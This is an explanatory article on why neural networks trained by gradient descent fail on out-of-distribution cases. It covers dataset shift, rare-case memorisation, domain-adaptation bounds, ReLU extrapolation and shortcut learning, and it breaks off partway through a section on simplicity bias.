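# Why deep learning struggles with new situations, and where gradient-based learning fails

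## What does a neural network learn from, and what counts as a new situation?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called a neural network learns a skill from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Most current systems for recognising images and producing text use it, as do a growing share of those for driving cars and forecasting weather. Neural networks usually do well on new cases that resemble their examples. On cases that do not, their results range from excellent to absurd, and their average test score is little help in predicting which.

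A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, which are the only part of the network that training changes. It then adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, usually one whose graph is curved or bent. The bottom layer holds the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the top layer holds the output, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show.

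Training changes a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output to the input. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) set out the procedure in the form that later work adopted: run the network forward, compute the gradient backward, then move each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

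### One training step by hand

A simple example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit h = w₁x and one output y = w₂h, leaving out the fixed function for simplicity. The weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the right answer 4.

1. Forward pass: h = 0.5 × 2 = 1, and y = 3 × 1 = 3. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss is ½(3 − 4)² = 0.5.
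2. Backward pass: the loss changes with y at the rate 3 − 4 = −1. Because y = w₂h, it changes with w₂ at the rate −1 × 1 = −1, and with h at the rate −1 × 3 = −3. Because h = w₁x, it changes with w₁ at the rate −3 × 2 = −6. The gradient is therefore (−6, −1).
3. Update: subtract a small multiple of the gradient, here 0.01 times. The new weights are w₁ = 0.56 and w₂ = 3.01.

The output for the input 2 is now about 3.37, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.2. A large network repeats the same multiplications through many layers, and at each unit it also multiplies by the slope of that unit's fixed function.

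The update depends only on the input, the right answer and the current weights. With several examples, the gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients for each example, so a case missing from the examples adds no term to the sum. Repeated updates bring w₁w₂ to 2, and the network then doubles any input. The training example (2, 4) fits squaring as well as doubling, but for the input 10 the two rules give 100 and 20. Since both rules have zero error on the training example, that error could not determine which one the network learned. It learned doubling because no setting of its two weights makes it square every input.

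Gradient-based learning can also fail before any such ambiguity arises. The gradient may carry no information about which parameter values would be better, some step in the system may have no derivative, or a situation may never produce an error to learn from.

### The average, and the assumption behind it

With N examples, training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

(1/N) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(x_N), y_N)]

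Here f is the network, L is the loss, and each pair (x, y) is an input with its right answer. Developers care about a different quantity, the expected loss on future cases. Classical learning theory connects the two. As Zhao (2026) describes it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the theory starts from a probability distribution over input–answer pairs and derives how large a sample must be before minimising the average loss on the sample comes close to the lowest possible average loss over the whole distribution. Similarly, a poll of a large random sample of voters gives a good estimate for the electorate it was drawn from, but no guarantee for another country.

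So the guarantee holds only if future cases come from the training distribution, meaning the same source as the training examples, with the same frequencies. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (IID). In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery said this assumption is "never true in the real world", because no dataset represents all of reality and because the world changes after data collection ends. A model trained on street images of Cambridge can start to fail when snow covers the ground or the camera maker updates the sensor. Beery also warned that many developers split one dataset at random into training and test parts, which puts images from the same place and time in both. The assumption then holds by construction, and the test score overstates how well the model will perform elsewhere.

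Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average loss, which can be low while the loss on some rare kind of case stays high.

Large current models are trained in stages, each with a different data distribution. Pretraining fits the network to a very large general collection, such as text from the web, usually by having it predict missing or following pieces. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own attempts and changes the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a case can therefore be familiar from one stage and new to another. Its example is a coding request in an unusual format. The pretraining text may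 contain many similar requests while the fine-tuning examples contain none, so the model fails to follow the instruction even though it has the knowledge.

They also note that developers often disclose little about their pretraining data, so outsiders can't check whether a test case was new. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a toy model trained from scratch, character by character, on TinyStories. The language model GPT-4 generated these short stories, which should contain no typing errors. Adding one typo to each of a chosen percentage of words therefore produces inputs that are new to the model, and the percentage controls how many unfamiliar words they contain. Outsiders don't have this much control when they test a commercial language model.

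### Five kinds of new situation

A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would never or almost never produce it. The term doesn't indicate why the case is missing, and the reason affects what could be done about it.

Some cases appear in the training data, but only rarely. A hospital's archive may hold three scans of an uncommon tumour among a hundred thousand others. Training on that archive includes computing an error for each of those three scans, but they have little effect on the average error.

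Other new situations lie outside the range of the training data. If a flood model is trained on river levels up to five metres and the river rises to seven, the variables and the physics are the same, but the level is higher than any in the data. A text longer than every training text is new in the same way.

A case can also be a new combination of known parts. Rumelhart and colleagues included an early test of this. They drew up two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, and wrote them out as 104 facts of the form "Colin, has aunt, Jennifer". After training on 100 of the facts, their network gave the right answer for the remaining four. The weights suggested how. Most hidden units ignored nationality, and some encoded a person's generation or branch of the family, so that facts about one tree carried over to the other. Four test cases are very few, but they are enough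 to rule out the claim that networks can never handle an unseen combination. (The "compositional shift" of Wang and colleagues is broader: it covers any use that differs from training in several respects at once, such as a question about a novel drug in a novel patient population, where the parts may be new as well.)

Sometimes the relation between input and answer changes. Before 2020, a hospital patient with fever and rapid breathing was a plausible case of bacterial sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Then COVID-19 began to produce similar signs. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined a widely used commercial warning system. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases to three weeks after, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts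 off after nurses complained. This is only circumstantial evidence that the relation changed, since the study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. The mix of patients had also changed, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and those who remained were sicker on average.

Finally, the task itself may be of a new type. A classifier with ten outputs, one per species, might receive a photograph of an eleventh species, for which it has no output. Or a language model might have to play a newly invented game, given its rules.

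Statistics has older terms for part of this. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs x and answers y. In covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs, P(x), change, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. In label shift, which the paper calls prior probability shift, the frequencies of the answers, P(y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes.

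Label shift is the least intuitive of these, and numbers like those in one of their examples help explain it. Suppose a blood measurement clusters around −1.5 in healthy patients and around 1.5 in sick ones, with variance 0.5 in both groups. If half of the patients are sick, the best cut-off is 0. If 80% are sick, the best cut-off drops to about −0.23, although the distribution of measurements within each group is the same. A model trained on the even split keeps its cut-off at 0 and misses more sick patients than it would with the lower cut-off.

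| New situation | Closest type of shift | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but present | Covariate shift, or label shift if the rare thing is a class | If the case stays as rare in use as it was in training, there is no shift at all |
| Outside the observed range | Covariate shift | The training data cannot confirm that the old relation holds out there |
| New combination of known parts | Covariate shift | Each part may be as common as before; only their joint frequency differs |
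| Changed relation | Concept shift | The inputs often change at the same time |
| New type of task | None | The question or the set of possible answers is different |

Under covariate shift, the right answer for any given input stays the same, so a network that had learned the relation between inputs and answers everywhere would lose no accuracy. If accuracy drops, the network learned that relation only where training inputs were dense. The 2012 paper's example of a harmful covariate shift is mistaken, because it moves the inputs of one class and the best cut-off along with them, which is impossible if P(y | x) stays fixed.

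Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of concept shift fails when training and test inputs do not cover the same region. If the training data include no river levels near seven metres, for example, there is no training relation at that level to compare with the new one. Usage of the term also varies. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts the appearance of new classes as concept shift. Different types of shift can also occur together, as they may have in the sepsis case. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called shifts in which both the inputs and the relation change "impossible to solve".

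### Interpolation or extrapolation?

A popular explanation of all these failures is that neural networks interpolate and cannot extrapolate. Whether that is true depends on what the words mean. In everyday use, interpolation is filling in between known values. In much of learning theory, a model "interpolates" when its loss on the training examples is zero, regardless of where new cases lie. The geometric sense uses the convex hull of the training points. For one variable, the hull is the range from the smallest value to the largest; for two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting for a point inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting for one outside it is extrapolation.

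Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that the geometric sense is nearly useless for data such as images. A point is outside the hull if it lies beyond all the data in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions: as d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that formula gives about 11 trillion points. Even a 32 by 32 pixel colour thumbnail has 3,072 dimensions.

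Real images behave the same way. In one experiment, the three researchers described photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, by the 512 features that a trained network computes for each image, then kept only a few features chosen at random. With 10 features, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of a million training photographs. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did. Yet networks correctly classify most test photographs that fall outside the hull, so falling outside it cannot by itself explain a failure.

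Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the number of features overstates the number of dimensions that matter. He compressed the 128 features in the last hidden layer of several small networks and found that 8 numbers, sometimes 4, preserved their accuracy. Almost all test images lay inside the hull in this compressed space, so in that sense the networks were interpolating. With 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare them with those outside. The distance from a test image to the nearest training image predicted errors much better than whether it lay inside the hull. The networks usually classified an image correctly if it was just outside the hull but close to a training image, and were more likely to make errors on an image inside the hull that was far from every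 training image.

He tested small networks on handwritten digits and thumbnail images, and some of the distance measures did not follow the pattern for one pairing of network and dataset. Distance also depends on the features used to measure it, which are themselves a product of training. Still, both papers reject the hull as a predictor of errors, and the distances suggest that errors depend instead on coverage, meaning how densely the training examples sample the kind of case at hand.

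## Why do rare cases have so little influence on what is learned?

Training reduces an average, so a kind of case affects the result in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a share p of the training examples belongs to some rare kind. The average loss is then

(1 − p) × L_common + p × L_rare

where L_common and L_rare are the average losses on the common and the rare examples. The gradient has the same form, with p multiplying everything that the rare examples contribute. For three tumour scans in an archive of a hundred thousand, p is 0.00003.

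The small weight does the most harm when an update that helps the common cases hurts the rare ones. If the update lowers L_common by a and raises L_rare by b, the average loss still falls as long as (1 − p)a > pb, or equivalently b/a < (1 − p)/p. For the tumour scans that limit is about 33,000, so an update can raise the loss on the scans by 30,000 times as much as it lowers the loss on the common cases and still lower the average.

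A model with a single weight w illustrates the trade-off. Let the loss on common cases be ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the loss on rare cases be ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. If a fraction p of the examples are rare, the gradient of the average loss is (1 − p)w + p(w − 1), which is zero at w = p. When p is 0.001, training ends at w = 0.001, almost where it would end with no rare examples.

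If the rare cases instead have their own weight v, with loss ½(v − 1)², the conflict disappears because w can go to 0 and v to 1, bringing both losses to zero. In this model, p then affects only the speed of learning. If each update subtracts 0.1 times the gradient, halving the error in v takes about 6,900 updates, compared with 7 for w. Many training programs rescale the step for each weight separately, which shortens the delay but does not change the compromise value of a shared weight.

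Large networks often fit their rare training examples eventually. They have more weights than they need for the common cases, and the gradient from those cases shrinks as their loss approaches zero. Late in training, most of the remaining gradient therefore comes from the few examples the network still fits badly.

### The chance of seeing a rare case at all

A network can only fit a rare example that is in the training set. If examples are independent, the chance that a kind of case with frequency p is missing from a set of N examples is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). For a one-in-a-million event and a million examples, that is 37%. The chance of exactly one occurrence is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Cutting the chance of absence to 5% takes three million examples. Examples are often not independent, which makes the problem worse. A thousand video frames from one snowy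 drive add much less coverage than a thousand frames from a thousand drives.

Missing one rare kind of case hardly affects the average, but a long tail contains many such kinds. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million, together making up 10% of all cases. A million training examples would include none of about 37,000 of these kinds, and 3.7% of future cases would belong to them.

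Developers rarely have a list of kinds, let alone their frequencies. While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate, without such a list, the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a wildlife camera records 8 deer, 5 foxes, 3 hares, 2 badgers, 1 otter and 1 wildcat, two of the species appear exactly once among the 20 observations. The estimated chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is therefore 2/20, or 10%.

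A kind with frequency p is absent from N observations with probability (1 − p)^N, so on average it adds p(1 − p)^N to the share of future cases that are of unseen kinds. It appears exactly once with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1), so on average it adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the number of singletons (kinds seen once) divided by N. These two amounts are almost equal when p is small, so when they are summed over all kinds, the number of singletons divided by N estimates the unseen share without requiring any individual p.

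The estimate doesn't show what the unseen kinds are or how harmful errors on them would be. It also applies only when the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so recordings from summer cannot be used to estimate the chance of a new species in winter.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied this reasoning to language models, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that can answer a question or decline to. The later paper uses the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help with a new one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A program that always answers "I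 don't know" is an exception because it makes no false statements, but it fails at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the statistics of the text. The result also applies only to facts without a pattern, because where a pattern exists, examples of one kind can help with another.

### Why networks memorise single examples

Image classifiers typically fit 95% to 100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they classify far fewer new images correctly. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this memorisation is necessary for good accuracy when data are long-tailed, meaning that many kinds of example are rare.

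His model divides each class into subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will have only one example. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, similar images will probably appear after training, and memorising the example's label will help classify them. But the example may instead be an outlier so rare that nothing like it will appear again, in which case memorising it does not help. With only one example, a learner cannot tell which case applies, so it can only capture the useful examples by memorising the outliers too. It must also memorise a mislabelled example if the training set contains nothing similar and the label is still the best available guess.

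Feldman defined an example's memorisation score as the probability that a model gives the example its training label after training on it, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. If a network labels an odd photograph of a bee "bee" 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.85.

He also calculated how much a learner's error rises if it does not memorise. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/i (Zipf's law), about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that a learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best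 achievable rate of about 15%. That best rate is not zero because, by the Good–Turing estimate, the share of future cases from unseen subpopulations is about the same as the share of examples that are alone in theirs, here 17%, and a guess among ten classes is wrong nine times out of ten.

If Feldman is right, methods that limit memorisation should reduce accuracy. One such method, differential privacy, restricts how much any single example can change the trained model. He cites an experiment in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, which vary little, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers.

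The argument assumes that a learner does badly on a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it, and that one example then improves its predictions for the rest. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether real networks behave this way. Retraining a network without each example, often enough to get reliable scores, would have taken millions of runs, so they instead trained 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet, and 4,000 on samples of each of two smaller collections. For each example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

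On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but if the memorised images had been useless, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for individual memorised training images that raised accuracy on particular test images of the same class. They found such pairs for 2.9% of the test images in ImageNet and 8.9% of those in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Most of the affected test images depended on one training image. Removing the influential images from the CIFAR-100 training set (at most 1,015 of 50,000) lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the affected test images from 72.1%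 to 45.4%.

That drop is large partly because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their measured effect on those same test images. The strongest influences also came almost entirely from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which reflect how people assembled the collections. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influences, and in most of these the two images looked very similar without coming from the same set of photographs, as the theory predicts for rare subpopulations.

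In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), Zheng and Jiang found further support for the theory in language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features.

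### How accuracy depends on the number of examples

One example of a rare kind helps, but a model may need many more to reach good accuracy. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how accuracy depends on the number of examples for models trained on captioned images from the web. Developers often call the performance of these models "zero-shot", meaning that the models received no training examples for the test task. But the pretraining data may contain thousands of pictures of the things in the test, so the researchers counted them.

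They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects but also scenes and activities, from 27 test datasets. To count a concept in a pretraining dataset, they searched an index of the captions for its words and ran an automatic tagger over the images. They counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the image contained the concept. Both checks were needed because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image had no concept in common.

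Across five pretraining datasets and 34 models, performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(count)

Each further gain of the same size therefore takes ten times as many new examples as the last. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept adds 10 percentage points, the next 10 points take 9,000 more pictures. Over two-thirds of the concepts almost never appeared, and mostly the same concepts were rare in every dataset, so adding another web crawl would do little to even out the counts.

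This correlation could have another cause, because a dataset with more pictures of a concept is also more likely to contain near-copies of the test images. To check this, the researchers took a set of 200 million pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to the test data and tested a model trained on the rest. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the log-linear relation remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic images and captions with a different mix of concepts. These controls make near-copies an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out that rare concepts are also harder to recognise. The published curves also average over many concepts, so they don't show how much accuracy varies between concepts with the same count.

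The researchers also built a test set, Let It Wag!, from the 290 concepts with the lowest counts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It contains 130,000 images, spread evenly over the concepts. They tested 40 CLIP models, which classify images by matching them to written descriptions. All 40 did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Among the larger models, though, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.6 additional points on Let It Wag!, so the gap narrowed as accuracy rose. This is more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that models underperform on rare concepts regardless of their scale.

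Language models show a related effect. They often represent a relation such as "capital of" with a single linear function, which turns the internal representation of France into that of Paris and does the same for other countries. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) found that these linear representations form more reliably for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the pretraining text. The link was strong enough to use for estimating how often a term had appeared in a different model's training data.

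Unlike the evidence above, *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) changed the number of training examples of one concept, zero, while holding everything else fixed. The researchers trained language models the size of GPT-2 (124 million weights) on 10,000 sums such as 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. No sum included zero as a number, although the digit 0 appeared in answers such as 10. None of the models learned to solve sums with zero, whether or not they had first trained on English text. The researchers then mixed in between 1 and 1,024 sums with zero. With 64 of them, a model pretrained on English answered over 60% of the test sums correctly, and with 1,024 it answered over 90%. Models without that pretraining needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

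However, models did not always fail on a digit with no training examples. When Zeng and colleagues varied which digit they left out, the models did much better if it was from the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, than if it was 0 or 9. The models' internal representations of the middle digits resembled those of more other digits, which may have let the models interpolate. The models were small and answered without intermediate steps, so the result does not show what a much larger model would do.

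### Reweighting and oversampling

One remedy is to give rare examples more weight in the average. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each rare example by a factor k, so the total becomes (1 − p) × L_common + kp × L_rare. Oversampling repeats each rare example k times in the training data, which has the same effect on the expected gradient. With k = (1 − p)/p, the rare and common groups have equal influence. In the one-weight model above, this moves the result from w = p to w = 0.5.

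When the frequencies in use differ from those in training, a principled choice of k for each kind of case is its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. The weighted training average then matches the average in use, as long as the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Calculating k this way requires an estimate of the frequencies in use.

Neither method adds information about the rare cases. To give the three tumour scans the same influence as the other 99,997, k must be about 33,000. The effective sample size is then 12, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Half of the training signal now comes from three patients, and if all three scans came from the same scanner, the network may learn the shortcut of recognising that scanner. Any errors in their labels also count about 33,000 times as much.

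Reweighting can also have less effect than its factor suggests. If a network is large enough to reach zero loss on every training example, the parameters that do so minimise both the ordinary average loss and the reweighted one. The factor then affects only how quickly training reaches zero loss and which of the possible perfect fits it finds.

Neither method helps with a kind of case that has no examples, because there is no loss to multiply and nothing to repeat. Computing the principled factor would require dividing by zero. Someone has to supply examples from elsewhere, perhaps from a simulator, or the network has to generalize from related cases, as the arithmetic models did with the middle digits.

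### A bound on the error in a new domain

A model can do badly on rare cases and still get a good average test score, because rare cases count for little in that average, just as they do in the training loss. For example, a classifier might misclassify 1% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. Its error rate would be 1.06% on a test set where rare cases make up 0.1% of the examples, but 12.8% in a hospital where they make up 20%.

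Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how much worse a classifier can do in a new setting. A domain, in their terms, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the right answers. The source domain supplies the training data, and the target domain is where people will use the classifier. For a question with two possible answers, and leaving out a correction for finite samples, the bound is

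target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of wrong answers in the source domain, which ordinary testing can estimate.

The middle term, ½d, measures how differently classifiers can behave in the two domains. Any two classifiers that the learner could have produced disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between these fractions over all such pairs. Doubling and squaring illustrate the danger, since they agree on the training input 2 but disagree on 10.

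The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier available to the learner could achieve. If λ is large, no available classifier does well in both domains, so one chosen for its low source error will do badly in the target domain.

Suppose, for example, that the trained classifier makes errors on 2% of source inputs, and the best joint classifier makes errors on 1% of source inputs and 4% of target inputs, so λ is 1% + 4% = 5%. The two classifiers can disagree on at most 2% + 1% = 3% of source inputs. If ½d is 10 percentage points, they can disagree on at most 3% + 10% = 13% of target inputs. The joint classifier is wrong on 4% of target inputs, so the trained classifier is wrong on at most 13% + 4% = 17% of them. The actual error may be much lower.

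How much of this a developer can work out depends on what data is available from the target domain. With even a few target examples that have correct answers, the developer can estimate the target error directly and also train on those examples. Ben-David and colleagues analysed learners that minimise α × target error + (1 − α) × source error, measured on the available examples. Raising α reduces the effect of the mismatch between the domains but makes the result depend more on the few target examples. In their experiments on classifying opinions in text, a well-chosen α gave better results than using only one domain's data or weighting all examples equally.

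The divergence d can be estimated without target labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it does, the larger the divergence. For large networks this often yields a useless bound, because a flexible enough classifier can separate almost any two collections of photographs. That pushes ½d towards 1, and a bound of 100% excludes no possible error rate. Unlabelled inputs are not enough to estimate λ, which includes an error rate on the target domain, so Ben-David and colleagues had to assume that λ is small.

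Without data from the target domain, d is also unknown. We can measure only the source error, and more source data makes that measurement more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the other two terms. Any limit on the target error therefore has to come from knowledge about the new domain, such as a physical law that holds in both domains.

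## What does a network do where its training data leave the answer open?

Doubling and squaring both turn 2 into 4 but give different answers for 3. Similarly, a vast number of functions fit a million labelled photographs but disagree on other images. Which one a learner ends up with depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. In a neural network, this bias comes from the architecture, the starting weights, the step size and other details of training, many of which developers choose for convenience.

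### The no-free-lunch theorem

Learning from examples would be impossible without an inductive bias. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen the answers to three of them. The fourth answer could still be yes or no. If both are equally likely, every learner will get it right half the time, however it uses the first three. Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 extends this to any number of inputs. Averaged over all possible yes/no problems, every learner has an accuracy of 50% on inputs it has not seen. In a later version of the theorem, which does not average over problems, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that for every learner there is a task on which it will probably do badly although another learner gets every answer right.

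In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dispute the common claim that these theorems prove each problem needs its own specially designed learner. They argue that Wolpert averages mostly over problems nobody ever meets. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. There are few short programs, so almost all possible datasets have no short description. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k), which for k = 100 is less than one in 10^29. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets substantially.

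They also found that networks favour simple patterns, even in data they weren't designed for. Image-recognition networks generalised on airline-delay tables rearranged as pictures. The language model GPT-3 and untrained language models with random weights both gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate.

The theorem therefore does not show that deep learning must fail, but Goldblum and colleagues' reply does not guarantee that it will work in new situations either. They themselves distinguish the existence of unlearnable problems from a trained model's failure on out-of-distribution inputs. A preference for simple rules does not always determine the answer, since doubling and squaring are both simple.

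### Straight lines beyond the training range

A network with one input shows how an inductive bias determines the outputs that the training data leave open. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the fixed function at each unit. For an input z, it outputs max(0, z), so its graph is flat at zero for negative z, then bends and rises in a straight line. Adding up several such units gives a line with several bends.

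Suppose the target is y = x² and all training inputs lie between −1 and 1. Four hidden units already give a fair fit:

f(x) = ½ max(0, x) + ½ max(0, −x) + max(0, x − ½) + max(0, −x − ½)

This function equals x² at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, and differs from it by at most 0.0625 between those points. Its rightmost bend is at ½, so its slope is 1.5 everywhere beyond that point. A network with more units can follow the curve more closely, for example with 20 straight pieces of equal width between −1 and 1.

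| x | x² | Four units | 20 straight pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.5 | 18.1 |

The finer fit cuts the error at x = 0.75 from 0.0625 to 0.0025 but barely helps at x = 10. Even a perfect fit up to x = 1 would give the network a slope of 2 there, and a straight line continuing from that point at that slope reaches only 19 at x = 10.

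These weights are hand-picked, and gradient descent could in principle place further bends outside the training range. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) investigated what it does in practice. The researchers trained ReLU networks on various curves and fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in those predictions, which became straight almost as soon as the data ended. The paper also proves that, along any direction from the origin, the slope of a two-layer network approaches a constant, and that the difference between them shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but the experiments showed the same behaviour in ordinary networks of different widths and depths.

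Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. The networks could extrapolate linear functions when the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. If one input variable never changed during training, or some variables were always negative, errors outside the training range were much larger. Xu and colleagues link this to photo collections in which camels appear only in deserts. Such a collection lacks some combinations of animal and background, so it leaves open how much a network should rely on each.

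Extrapolating in a straight line is a property of ReLU networks, and networks with other fixed activation functions extrapolate differently. When each unit squared its input, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic target well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Xu and colleagues generalise this into a condition for success: the architecture or the inputs should already contain the non-linear steps of the target, which leaves only linear steps to learn. One of their tests was finding the shortest route through a network of roads. A standard algorithm, Bellman–Ford, solves it by repeating one update for every junction u:

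distance to u = minimum, over neighbouring junctions v, of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

Unlike the addition, taking the minimum is a nonlinear step. The researchers used graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly combines numbers from its neighbours. Versions that took the minimum over the neighbours extrapolated well to larger graphs and to road lengths outside the training range. Versions that summed over the neighbours had to learn the minimum from examples, and they extrapolated badly even though they did well inside the range. In another test, on bodies moving under gravity, the researchers supplied a term from Newton's law as an extra input. This gave the network no new information, but it left only linear steps to learn, and the network extrapolated better.

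The proof of the condition covers only a simpler task, finding the largest number of connections at any node, so the support for it elsewhere is experimental. The condition also requires the designer to know the form of the answer in advance. Designers can do this for shortest routes and gravity, but nobody can write down a formula that separates photographs of camels from photographs of cows.

### Shortcuts

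In images and text, the training data often leave open which of several features the answer depends on. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in training but not in the conditions of use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. In this case using the shortcut lowers the loss, because the doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, and the most accurate predictor on such data would then have to use the ink. But when a clinic uses the network to make the diagnosis, doctors have not yet marked the lesion.

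Using a shortcut may also barely change the loss, as an experiment by D'Amour and colleagues with the language model BERT suggests. They fine-tuned BERT to score how similar two sentences are, then compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". The two scores should be about equal if the network doesn't rely on stereotypes about the profession. They computed the difference between the scores for many professions and correlated it with the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics.

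They did this for 100 networks, from five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tuning runs each. All the networks had the same architecture and training data, and differed only in the random numbers used during training. On the ordinary test, their correlations with human ratings were all between 0.87 and 0.90, but their correlations with the employment statistics ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Chance in training had a large influence on how much each network used the shortcut available in the data.

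### Simplicity bias

Training also favours simple features, so chance is not the only influence. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset to measure how strong this preference is. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the class, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

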